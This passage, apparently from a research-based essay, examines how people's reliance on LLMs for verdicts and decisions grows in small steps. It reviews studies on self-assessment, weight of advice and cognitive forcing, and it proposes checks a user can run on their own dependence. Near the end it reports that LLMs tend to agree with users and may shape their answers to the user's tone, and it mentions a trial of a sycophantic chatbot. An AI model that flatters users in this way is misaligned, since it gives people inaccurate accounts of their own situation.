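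Vagueness explains why she can't identify the step that went too far, but not why the total is bad. That requires each step to do some harm, too little to notice on its own. Suppose each email she hands over saves five minutes. Three hundred of them save 25 hours, but she loses three hundred chances to practise working out what to say to people. She might think this a good trade or a terrible one, but she never considered it, because she only ever decided about one email at a time, and losing one chance to practise makes almost no difference.

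Reliance that grows by small steps is a problem only for people who would reject the result. An estate agent who has an LLM write forty property descriptions a week might look back on two thousand of them and be delighted.

People's preferences may also depend on whether they are thinking about one answer or about the longer term. Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of replies to personal questions, in which one reply gave a verdict and the other left the user to decide. Those asked which they preferred chose the reply without a verdict 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation. Chance could easily explain why the second figure is above half, so people didn't clearly think that verdicts would hold them back. But chance would not readily explain the gap between the two figures, which suggests that someone who picks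 the answer they prefer each time may not be picking what they would want over a year.

### Why the next task seems harder

After experiments on fractions and reading, Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might gradually hand over more work to AI. The first is that people who see an AI finish tasks in seconds may come to expect that speed, and doing the same work alone may then feel harder than it used to. They compare this to how people get used to good fortune until it no longer makes them happier. Each task a person hands over would then make the next one more tempting to hand over.

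Their second suggestion is that people who rarely work alone never learn what they can do. Struggling with a problem and solving it gives someone a reason to keep trying next time, which they don't get if they ask an AI, even if they could have solved it themselves.

Both suggestions are hypotheses. Liu and colleagues recorded whether people solved or skipped problems, but didn't ask how hard the problems felt or how well people thought they could do alone.

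A toy example with invented numbers shows how the first process could work. An ordinary task, such as replying to a colleague, feels like 10 units of effort to someone who delegates any task that feels like more than 12. Each delegation makes every unaided task feel 3% harder, so after *n* delegations the ordinary task feels like 10 × 1.03ⁿ units.

| Tasks delegated so far | Easy task | Ordinary task | Hard task |
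|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 (delegated) |
| 6 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 15.5 (delegated) |
| 7 | 9.8 | 12.3 (delegated) | 16.0 (delegated) |
| 14 | 12.1 (delegated) | 15.1 (delegated) | 19.7 (delegated) |

At first this person delegates only hard tasks. After seven delegations they also delegate the ordinary task, and after fourteen, even the easy one. They never change their rule, so if a friend asked, they would honestly say they use AI only for things that take a lot of effort, as they always have.

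The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each delegation made unaided work feel only 1% harder, the ordinary task would pass 12 after nineteen delegations instead of seven. More importantly, the toy case assumes that working alone never reverses the increase. If doing a task alone undid the 3%, the ordinary task would never feel harder than 10.3 to someone who alternated between delegating and working alone. Nobody has measured either rate in real people. People may also delegate more because AI has become better or easier to use. In the toy case, that would lower the limit of 12 without changing the felt effort, and delegating more might then be reasonable.

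#### Experiments on very easy tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. Across three studies, they gave Americans tasks that took less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming the colour that black and white make when mixed. Each task had an easier and a harder version.

In the first study, people had a chatbot below the answer box and used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group, who only read the tasks and said how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for 33%. On the easier versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. The gap may exaggerate how badly people predict their own behaviour, because the groups were different people, and those with a chatbot on the page may have tried it out of curiosity. Yu and colleagues also counted a single message as use, even when someone was only checking an answer they already had.

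In the second study, the researchers randomly chose who would use AI. People had expected it to save about 56 seconds a task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, and that saving could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower, largely because they had to type or paste the question. So the small steps aren't always sensible, even individually. Someone who asks an AI to add 27 and 56 loses time as well as a little practice. AI also reduced the mental effort people reported, though by less than others had predicted.

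The third study tested whether using AI leads people to use it more. Some people had to do two tasks with AI, and others did two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Another group, who had filled in a personality questionnaire instead of doing the first two tasks, chose AI about as often as those who had started alone. This suggests that using AI raised later use, and that working alone did little to lower it.

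The details only partly support Liu and colleagues' first hypothesis. People who had just used AI were less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone, so their sense of time had apparently changed. But they were no more likely to say that working alone would take more mental effort, which is the change assumed in the toy case. They may simply have kept doing what they had just been doing, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The study measured a habit only minutes old, so it can't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

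### Trust in the AI and doubt about oneself

The woman's trust in the AI and in her own ability might change along with her effort. Each time the AI writes a good email, she has more reason to trust it and one fewer recent success of her own to remember.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University of 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist largely of handling information. All of them used generative AI at least weekly. They described 936 examples of using it at work and said whether they had thought critically in each, for instance by checking the output against another source. They said they had in 59% of cases. They also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5.

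| One more point of confidence in... | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| the AI's ability to do the task | About 50% lower |
| their own ability to do it without AI | About 30% higher |
| their ability to evaluate the AI's output | About 36% higher |

Once the researchers had taken these ratings into account, people's general trust in generative AI made no detectable difference to how much they thought, but those who trusted it with the particular task tended to think less. One worker who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional knew it could do this easily, "so I just never thought about it". Others doubted their own ability, one to check grammar and another to write a legal letter. Lee and colleagues report that such doubts led people to accept the AI's output by default.

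This could become a cycle. A person who trusts the AI checks its work less, so they notice fewer of its mistakes and trust it more. Lee and colleagues also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people lose the practice that would have prepared them for the exceptions. Someone might let an LLM write all their birthday messages and thank-you notes, intending to write the letter to a dying friend themselves, and then find that they are badly out of practice.

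But each person took the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone's trust grew or self-confidence shrank. The causes could also run the other way, since people who examine an AI's output closely will find errors and may therefore lose confidence in it. And thinking less about the output is sometimes sensible, as when the AI is reliable and little is at stake. The workers also judged their own thinking, and Lee and colleagues found that some confused putting less effort into the task with thinking less critically about it.

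Too much self-confidence may also lead people to turn down help they need. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI adviser, and did worse, than people who judged themselves accurately.

### What 52 people's chat histories showed

Researchers need to follow the same people for years to see whether their reliance grows. Cheng and colleagues did this by building a website where users of ChatGPT or Claude could donate their chat histories, uploading everything they had ever typed. An LLM sorted the messages into the eight roles described earlier, such as decision-maker and strategist, and the researchers received only the labels and dates. The site then showed each person how often they had made oracle-style requests.

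Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 used AI regularly for personal matters and had enough past conversations. Fifty-two of them completed the study and donated 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

| Measure, within each person | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Number of messages of all kinds | × 2.02 |
| Number of oracle-style requests | × 2.27 |
| Odds that a personal question was oracle-style | × 1.40 |
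| Odds that any message at all was oracle-style | × 1.09 (could be chance) |

Odds are the ratio of how often something happens to how often it doesn't. If someone phrased half of their personal questions as requests for a verdict, and the odds rose 1.40-fold each year, that share would reach 58% after one year and 66% after two. Among personal questions, requests for interpretations and decisions became more common, while requests for options became less common.

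The last two rows can both be true if personal questions became a smaller share of what people sent, perhaps because they found many other uses for AI. People also asked AI to write personal messages for them much less often, with the odds roughly halving each year. When Cheng and colleagues left writing out, oracle-style requests did grow as a share of everything people sent, with the odds multiplying by 1.30 each year.

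So whether these people became more reliant depends partly on what we count. If the share of oracle-style requests stays flat while total use doubles, people are still asking for twice as many verdicts. For someone worried about losing practice, the number of judgements they hand over matters more than the share of all their chats those judgements make up. The number they made without opening the app would matter even more, but chat histories don't record it.

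Comparing each person with their own past rules out the explanation that later donors were simply keener on verdicts, but it doesn't rule out changes in the AI. ChatGPT was far better in 2026 than in 2022, so asking it for a verdict may have become more reasonable. People may also have learned to type less. "Which one?" looks more oracle-style than three paragraphs of hesitation ending in the same question, even if the person has thought equally hard. The 52 donors were also heavy users willing to upload years of conversations, so they aren't typical of the public. Cheng and colleagues found no significant change in the oracle-style share in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, but that collection covers only about a year and doesn't follow the same people throughout.

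#### What the donors believed about themselves

Before uploading anything, the donors ranked the roles in which they had used AI over the past six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one, which is somewhat better than the six or seven expected from guessing at random among eight roles.

The donors also tended to underestimate how often they used the AI in oracle-style roles. When such a role was among a person's three most frequent, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it off the list 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. Both figures were the same when the researchers counted only messages from those six months. As a group, the donors ranked decision-maker third, but it was the most common role in their messages. They ranked deliberator (asking the AI to lay out considerations without judging) second, but it was the second least common.

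Some of this gap may come from the labels. A donor who asked "Was I rude to her?" and then thought hard about the reply could fairly say that the AI had helped them think it through, while the classifier recorded a request for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues described the roles in plain language to reduce such misunderstandings, and 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate. But people readily accept a plausible description of themselves, particularly when it comes with charts and examples from their own messages.

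Two-thirds expressed surprise. One donor wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another described turning to AI for decisions when stressed and working things out alone again when life returned to normal. That donor's reliance evidently rises and falls, which the toy case doesn't allow for.

The donors' reactions are the most direct evidence on whether people object to the total reliance their small steps add up to. After seeing their results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said fewer oracle-style requests. Sixteen of these wanted to change how they made decisions, for instance by trusting their instincts more, and three wanted to change how they wrote to the AI. Seven donors planned to expand their use of AI, and six planned no change.

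So the puzzle probably describes a large minority of these people rather than most of them, and even that may be an overestimate. The website described oracle-style use to donors as "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative as "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to learn that they mostly do the first. When the researchers asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, only 22 people leaned towards being helped to reach their own conclusion, while 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support and six leaned towards being told what to do. Nobody checked whether the 19 who meant to cut down did so.

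### Whether the AI encourages requests for a verdict

The donated histories can't show why people ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues tested two possible reasons: what people think they are talking to and how it behaves.

In the first experiment, 520 people discussed a real decision they were unsure about in their relationships or work. Half talked to one of three recent AI models and believed their partner was an AI. The others were told they were talking to another participant, but their partner was also an LLM, instructed to act like a person, with delays to make it convincing. People who thought they were talking to an AI made oracle-style requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who thought they were talking to a person. About 65% of the first group and 51% of the second made at least one such request.

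The two groups saw different replies as well as different labels, because an LLM playing a fellow participant writes differently from one playing an assistant. It might mention its own troubles or hesitate to give advice, which could discourage people from asking. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at the second message, which people wrote after a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, but one reply may be enough to affect what people write. A cleaner test would give both groups identical replies and change only the label.

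About half the people who thought they were talking to a stranger also asked for a verdict at least once, so the wish for one didn't begin with AI. An LLM may strengthen that wish because it is always available and seems knowledgeable, and perhaps because it seems friendly. Within the AI group, people who had described AI with warmer metaphors were more likely to ask for a verdict, although people who already enjoy asking AI for advice may also describe it more warmly.

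The second comparison reused data from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people regularly talked to one of three chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with users and affirmed what they said, another challenged them, and the balanced one did neither. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

The chatbot that contradicted people had the same effect as the one that agreed with them, so flattery doesn't seem to be what draws people in, even though users often approve of replies that hand them a judgement. Both chatbots took sides, and perhaps hearing a chatbot's opinions leads people to ask for more of them. The differences between the three groups didn't widen over the three weeks, so the trial offers little evidence that the habit grows. The effect was also only about one percentage point, and the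 trial wasn't designed to study requests for verdicts.

### Misjudging one's own performance

The donors misjudged how they used AI, and people can also misjudge how well they perform with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 246 people twenty logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem.

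| Problems solved, out of 20 | What participants estimated afterwards | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participant without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (a different group of 3,543 people) |

Participants overestimated their scores by about three and a half problems. They also overestimated ChatGPT's score by four, which probably explains much of the error. Someone who thought the AI got almost 18 right and mostly accepted its answers would reasonably guess 16 or 17 for themselves. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a report from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, most people rarely sent more than one message per question. That gave them little chance to see where the AI went wrong.

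People who knew more about how AI works overestimated themselves slightly more. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it suggests that technical knowledge alone won't protect people from the mistake. A second study of 452 people, which included a group without AI and paid people for judging their performance accurately, found the same pattern. The pattern also fits the earlier finding that access to an AI raised people's confidence no matter how often the AI was wrong.

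Better AI may partly solve this problem. The study used GPT-4o, and a current model would probably get nearly all of these problems right, so a guess of 17 would no longer be too high. But a better model wouldn't help people judge what they can do alone. Before the session, participants thought they would solve 11.64 problems without AI. After about forty minutes of working on these same problems, their estimate was 11.61. Working with the AI had apparently taught them nothing about their own ability, as Liu and colleagues' second hypothesis would predict. Judging by the comparison group, their estimate was about two problems too high, though the groups may have differed in ability.

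Other evidence goes against that hypothesis. In an experiment on 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared the scores people predicted for themselves on a final test with their actual scores. Those who had worked without AI did 0.93 of a question better than they had predicted, and those who had worked with an ordinary AI did 0.53 better. This difference could be due to chance, and individual predictions were about equally scattered in both groups. On average, people underestimated their scores, and there was no sign that AI had made them worse at predicting them.

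*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports small to moderate declines in people's awareness of their own thinking, and in how accurately they judge it, when they routinely outsource work and seldom evaluate themselves. But the review's purpose was to collect negative effects, so it isn't a balanced sample of the research. People who seldom evaluate themselves may also have judged themselves badly before they ever used an AI.

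#### Autonomy self-deception

Bracker and van Woudenberg use the term "autonomy self-deception" for keeping up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. The woman with the emails would be an example if she still thought she was good with people and only used AI to save time, when she could no longer answer her sister without it.

"Self-deception" normally implies a motive for not seeing the truth, and some users may have one. One donor felt "a little gross" on learning how often they had asked AI what to do, and people tend not to look closely at habits that make them feel that way. But most of the errors described here can occur without such a motive. The people who took the logic test had no way of knowing how many answers ChatGPT had got wrong, and someone who makes a few requests a day for six months can easily lose track of what kind they were.

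Autonomy self-deception also requires two things that researchers have so far measured separately. Fernandes and colleagues found that people overestimated their performance, but those people had used the AI for less than an hour, which is hardly long enough to become dependent. Cheng and colleagues found that people misjudged how they had used AI over the past six months, but didn't test what those people could do without it. To identify autonomy self-deception, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, ask them how well they expect to do without AI, and then test them. The term would fit if their scores fell while their expectations stayed the same.

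Some people probably make the opposite mistake and underestimate what they can do without AI. The workers who didn't trust themselves to check grammar or write a legal letter may have been quite capable of both. If so, they relied on AI because they had too little confidence in their own ability, and they might do better than they expect on a test without AI.

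## Checks a user can run and what each can show

Someone who doubts they could write a legal letter without AI can find out by writing one. People can adapt other research methods almost as easily, for example by answering a question before seeing the AI's answer. But a person testing themselves has no control group, completes far fewer tasks than a study's participants do in total, and knows what the test is for. Dependence can come from weakened ability, effort or self-trust, and no single check detects all three.

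### Writing down an answer before asking

In one check, the user writes down an answer, their main reason for it and how sure they are before asking the AI. They then ask without mentioning their answer, and note the AI's recommendation and their own final decision. Over some months, the first answers form a record of the user's unaided judgement, and comparing them with the final decisions shows how readily the user defers to the AI.

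A user who hasn't recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's can only count how often they agree with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement doesn't distinguish relying on the AI from having already thought the same. How much a user likes the advice is no better a guide to how much they rely on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed how much they donated compared with no advice.

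#### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, psychologists measure how far someone moves towards advice with a fraction called the weight of advice:

(final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a person preparing to negotiate a salary thinks 60,000 would be fair. An LLM suggests 70,000, and they decide to ask for 69,000. They moved 9,000 of the 10,000 between their figure and the LLM's, so the weight they gave the advice is 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.9. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it completely.

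A weight of 0.9 is unusually high. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser sounded bad, 37% when the adviser was described neutrally and 48% when the adviser sounded good.

But a high weight is not by itself a sign of poor judgement. If the 60,000 was a guess and the LLM found the employer's published pay scale, moving most of the way to the LLM's figure was sensible. Averaging the two figures works best when the person and the adviser are about equally good, and an LLM may be much better or much worse than the person. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* notes that people often give valuable advice too little weight, so a low weight is not a sign of good judgement either.

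The fraction is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes. If the LLM had suggested 60,500 and the person had then remembered a friend's salary and settled on 62,000, the weight would be 4. Such cases are best left out. An average can also mislead, because someone with an average of 0.5 may always move halfway towards the AI's answer, or may ignore it half the time and adopt it the other half. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a similar warning about averages from earlier research.

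A change over time is more informative. Suppose the person's average weight on questions about pay rises from 0.4 in January to 0.9 in June. The AI may have improved, or the person may have learned that it is good at such questions. They may also have stopped trusting themselves, or stopped putting effort into a first answer that they expect the AI to correct. Comparing the first answers with salaries that employers later confirmed helps to separate these explanations. If the first answers are as accurate in June as in January, the person has kept the ability and changed only how much they trust themselves or the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time, so there is little to compare such a log with.

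It would also help to know whether the person gives good advice more weight than bad advice. A weight of 0.9 on good advice and 0.1 on bad advice would be excellent, while 0.9 on both would mean they can't tell the two apart. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 46 physicians in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw an LLM's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

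Physicians switched 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the LLM was right, and held firm 64.6% of the time when they were right and the LLM was wrong. But only 48 of the 736 answers were of the second kind, about one per physician. Those are enough to describe the group, but we can learn almost nothing from them about any one physician. A person keeping a log at home will also have few cases of bad advice to learn from, and fewer still as AI improves. An LLM that is right 95% of the time will give bad advice on average once in twenty questions.

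Looking at the sources didn't always stop physicians from abandoning a correct answer when the LLM gave a wrong one. Those who thought a source supported the LLM's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. A user who logs that they "checked the source" may therefore have checked only that it seemed to agree with the AI.

#### How a first answer can mislead

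People tend to stick to an answer once they have given it, and *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* explains that this anchoring can make them think less about the advice that follows. Advice that agrees with them can also mislead. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research in which pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When an AI's estimate matched a pathologist's mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, which the researchers called "false confirmation". Users make this more likely if they tell an LLM what they think before asking, since it may simply agree.

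### Research on making people decide first

Designers can build the same check into software, so that people must think before they see the AI's advice. Doctors already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, a practice called *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

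| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing methods more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without any AI. All three methods worked about equally well, so deciding first had no clear advantage over a 30-second wait.

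Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so we can infer from the averages that when it was right, people with forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who only got an explanation. People with forcing apparently rejected more bad advice but also somewhat more good advice, which is the trade-off in the override formula.

People tended to do better against a wrong AI when they used the designs they liked and trusted less. The benefit depended on how much they enjoyed thinking hard. Among people who enjoyed it, forcing raised the share who found both the right ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups gained about equally on the easier task of finding the ingredient.

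Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made people follow the AI more, and also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time and become a formality. A moderate amount of interruption may work best. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier research on pauses in conversations with AI, which found that people skimmed when there were too few pauses and felt burdened when there were too many.

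#### Time to think

Whether it helps to start a task without AI seems to depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read several documents about a local dispute over contaminated land and write an essay defending a decision. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments.

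| Access to an LLM | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Given 30 minutes, people who started alone wrote better essays than people who had the LLM from the start, but given 10 minutes, they wrote worse ones. Any single gap in the 30-minute column could be due to chance, but the overall reversal is unlikely to be.

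Those who got the LLM for the last ten of their 30 minutes also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. So an LLM may correct some of the stubbornness that comes from settling on an answer alone. Thinking first and asking later looks like a good order for someone with a week to answer a job offer, but it is a poor one for someone who has only minutes to decide.

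#### Friction while writing

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 398 people wrote about the four-day working week. One group's assistant taught and asked questions, but wrote text for them only once their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument. This group spent longer writing than people who had an ordinary chatbot from the start, and found that it took more effort. They were then faster at judging AI-written passages, so their whole session took about as long.

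To find out whether the delay alone explained this, the researchers gave another group the writing help after the same number of minutes, whatever they had written. This group sent fewer messages to the AI and took longer over the passages, but spotted about as many of the errors. The researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

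In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six obstacles to chatbot use on 24 people. One made them draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. Another blurred the reply unless they held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. All six made the work slower and harder, but also made people feel the result was more their own. Since holding down keys adds no ideas, a feeling of ownership is weak evidence that someone has done the thinking. The effects on memory were mixed, and people put some of their effort into getting past the obstacles instead of doing the task.

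In all these experiments, the software imposed the delay. Someone who only promises to think first can skip that step whenever they are tired, which may be when they are most inclined to rely on AI. Gaps in the log are therefore worth noting too.

### Doing a sample of tasks without AI

A first answer that someone writes in a minute before consulting AI may understate what they can do. A better test is to finish some tasks without AI and score them. Experiments that take AI away do this with groups, and one person can do something similar over four weeks.

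Suppose the person with the job offer turned it down to stay near their father and is now looking for work closer to home. Each weekday they pick two small tasks with right answers, such as working out the monthly take-home pay for a salary, listing the essential requirements in a long advert, or finding a mistake that a friend has planted in a cover letter. They toss a coin to decide which task to do alone and which to do with the LLM, because otherwise they would probably keep the easy ones for themselves. After four weeks they have done 20 tasks each way.

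Each day they also make one small decision with no right answer, such as which of two adverts to reply to first or whether to tell a recruiter about their father's illness. They toss a coin again to decide whether they may consult the LLM.

Suppose a user gets 14 of 20 unaided tasks right and 17 of 20 aided ones. The gap of three could easily be luck, and even a real gap wouldn't show dependence. To check for dependence, the user has to repeat the test some months later and compare the two unaided scores.

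#### What twenty tasks can show

A score of 14 out of 20 is 70%, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85% (the 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method). Someone who gets half of such tasks right in the long run could score 14 in a lucky month, and someone who gets five-sixths right could score 14 in an unlucky month.

The second test is just as imprecise. If the first score was 14, the second would have to fall to six or seven before luck was an unlikely explanation. A fall to 11 could easily be luck, although a real drop from 70% to 55% would matter a great deal to someone whose job involved such tasks. A person would need about 350 tasks in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%. At one unaided task per weekday, the first test alone would take well over a year, and so much practice would probably change the ability the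 test is meant to measure.

One person can therefore detect only large declines this way. They can learn more from the same 20 tasks by recording more than whether they got each one right. The invented results below illustrate this.

| | First test | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided tasks right, out of 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Score they predicted beforehand | 13 | 7 |
| Tasks they started within five minutes | 19 | 12 |

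The fall in the user's score from 14 to 11 is inconclusive. The fall in tasks started promptly, from 19 to 12, is less likely to be due to chance, and suggests that the user has become less willing to start tasks alone. The user also now predicts a much lower score than they get, so they may have lost confidence in themselves. If the score had fallen to 5 while the prediction stayed at 13, they would have lost ability without noticing.

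The test can still mislead if the second set of tasks is harder than the first. Drawing both sets at random from one large pool would help prevent this. People also try harder when they know they are being observed, even if only by themselves, so someone who completes all 20 tasks for the test might give up on the same tasks on an ordinary day.

#### Scoring decisions that have no right answer

The job seeker can record whether they chose between the two adverts by the end of the day and how many relevant considerations they listed before consulting anyone, even though nobody can mark the choice itself as right or wrong. Zhi and colleagues scored essays in a similar way, by counting valid arguments without treating either side of the dispute as correct.

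A user can also write down why the LLM changed their mind. Suppose it did so in six of the ten decisions they consulted it about in a month. In four, it pointed out a fact or an argument they had missed, such as a clause about weekend shifts. In the other two, they can name no reason except its recommendation. Those two are cases of deference, and if the number rises to five or six in a later month, the user is leaving more of the judgement to the LLM. They may undercount these cases, since almost any recommendation comes with a reason they can copy down.

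A friend can reduce this problem by reading the written reasons without knowing which decisions involved the LLM. The friend can't judge whether the choice was correct, but may notice that the reasons leave out something the job seeker has talked about for years.

### Explaining the decision without the transcript

A day or so after deciding, the user explains the decision to somebody with the app closed. The user gives their main reasons, the best reason against the decision, and what would change their mind. The listener should then ask something that the conversation with the AI probably didn't cover, such as "What if they could only offer you four days a week?"

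Trying to explain a decision tests whether the user understands it, and whether they were persuaded or simply deferred to the AI. Zhi and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect AI users to do worse. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the LLM throughout scored 2.03 on remembering the documents, compared with 2.99 for those who never had it. But the groups barely differed in how they rated their own critical thinking. Someone who feels they thought a decision through may therefore still struggle to explain it, so trying to explain it is a better check than relying on that feeling.

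A person with a good memory can pass this check by reciting the AI's reasons, so their answer to an unexpected question matters more than their prepared explanation. The check can also fail people who decided for themselves. A job seeker may turn down a post because something about the manager made them uneasy, but be unable to say what it was. That judgement is still their own, and it may be a good one. Failure is more worrying when the person remembers that the AI gave convincing reasons but can't remember what they were.

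### Asking for the opposite case

A user can rate how much they favour an option from 0 to 10, ask the AI for the best case for it, and then rate it again. In a new conversation, they ask for the best case against it and give a third rating. If the score goes from 5 to 8 and then down to 2, their view seems to depend on which argument they read last.

This check looks for opinions that an AI could push either way, like those of the undecided people in the experiment on basic income. A single change in rating is weak evidence of this, because a person who hears an important objection for the first time should change their mind. A steady rating doesn't prove independence either, since stubborn people's ratings are also steady.

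Repeating the check makes it more useful. The user can run it on ten decisions, tossing a coin each time to choose which case to read first. If the order had no effect, they would side with the case they read last about half the time. Doing so in nine or ten of the ten decisions would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, whereas seven or more would happen about 17% of the time.

The check may reveal a problem without fixing it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested related exercises on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

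People rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, but the group that used them accepted faulty drafts most often, while the group that looked for assumptions accepted them least often. Neither group differed clearly from the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than doing neither exercise. These results are too fragile to recommend one exercise over the other, but they suggest that people can find an exercise helpful without getting better at spotting mistakes.

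### Reviewing past chats by type of request

A user can look through past chats to see what they asked for, which people often misremember. They can randomly pick 50 personal questions from this month and 50 from a year ago, and label each with one of Cheng and colleagues' eight roles. If 30 of the 50 recent questions ask for a verdict, the true share could be from about 46% to 72%, so the user could detect only a large change.

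An LLM can remove this uncertainty by labelling every message, but it introduces errors of its own. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the LLM gave the same label as a human expert about 73% of the time. These errors matter less when comparing two periods if the same LLM labels both, since it will probably make similar mistakes in each. The analysis also reduces privacy, because the website that Cheng and colleagues built sends a user's chat history to Google's Gemini for labelling.

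A rise in requests for a verdict is a good reason to try the other checks, but it doesn't establish dependence, because chats don't record which decisions a person made alone or what they did with the replies.

#### Asking an AI whether one depends on it

An easier check is to ask the LLM, "Am I too dependent on you?" If it can search the user's past conversations, it might describe them fairly and point out, for example, that the user now asks about every message to their sister and a year ago asked about none. But it has no record of the letters they wrote without it, and it can't observe what they do when it is unavailable. The classifier in the Claude study had the same limitation when it rated reliance.

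The wording of the question may also affect the answer, because LLMs tend to agree with their users. A user can test this by asking twice in separate conversations, once sounding worried and once sounding sure that everything is fine. If the answer changes with the tone, it is unreliable. A consistent answer could still be wrong. The company that runs the assistant also has a commercial interest in people continuing to use it, which may or may not affect the answer.

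People may also believe the result too readily. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people who donated their chats agreed more strongly that the report on them was accurate (5.9 out of 7) than that it had made them think more carefully about how they used AI (4.8). Someone who asks an LLM whether they are dependent, and believes the answer because the LLM gave it, is also outsourcing that judgement to the LLM.

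An LLM is more useful for helping with the other checks. It can sort old messages, set practice tasks, mark the tasks that have right answers, and ask awkward questions about a decision the user has just explained. The user can check a sample of its sorting and marking, then draw their own conclusions.

### Noting one's reaction to an outage

When the assistant is unavailable, the user can note what they were doing, whether they carried on, how they felt and how the work turned out. Outages are rare, so the user can also have a friend pick a day each month for them to go without the assistant, and tell them only that morning. If the user knew the date in advance, they could ask all their questions the night before.

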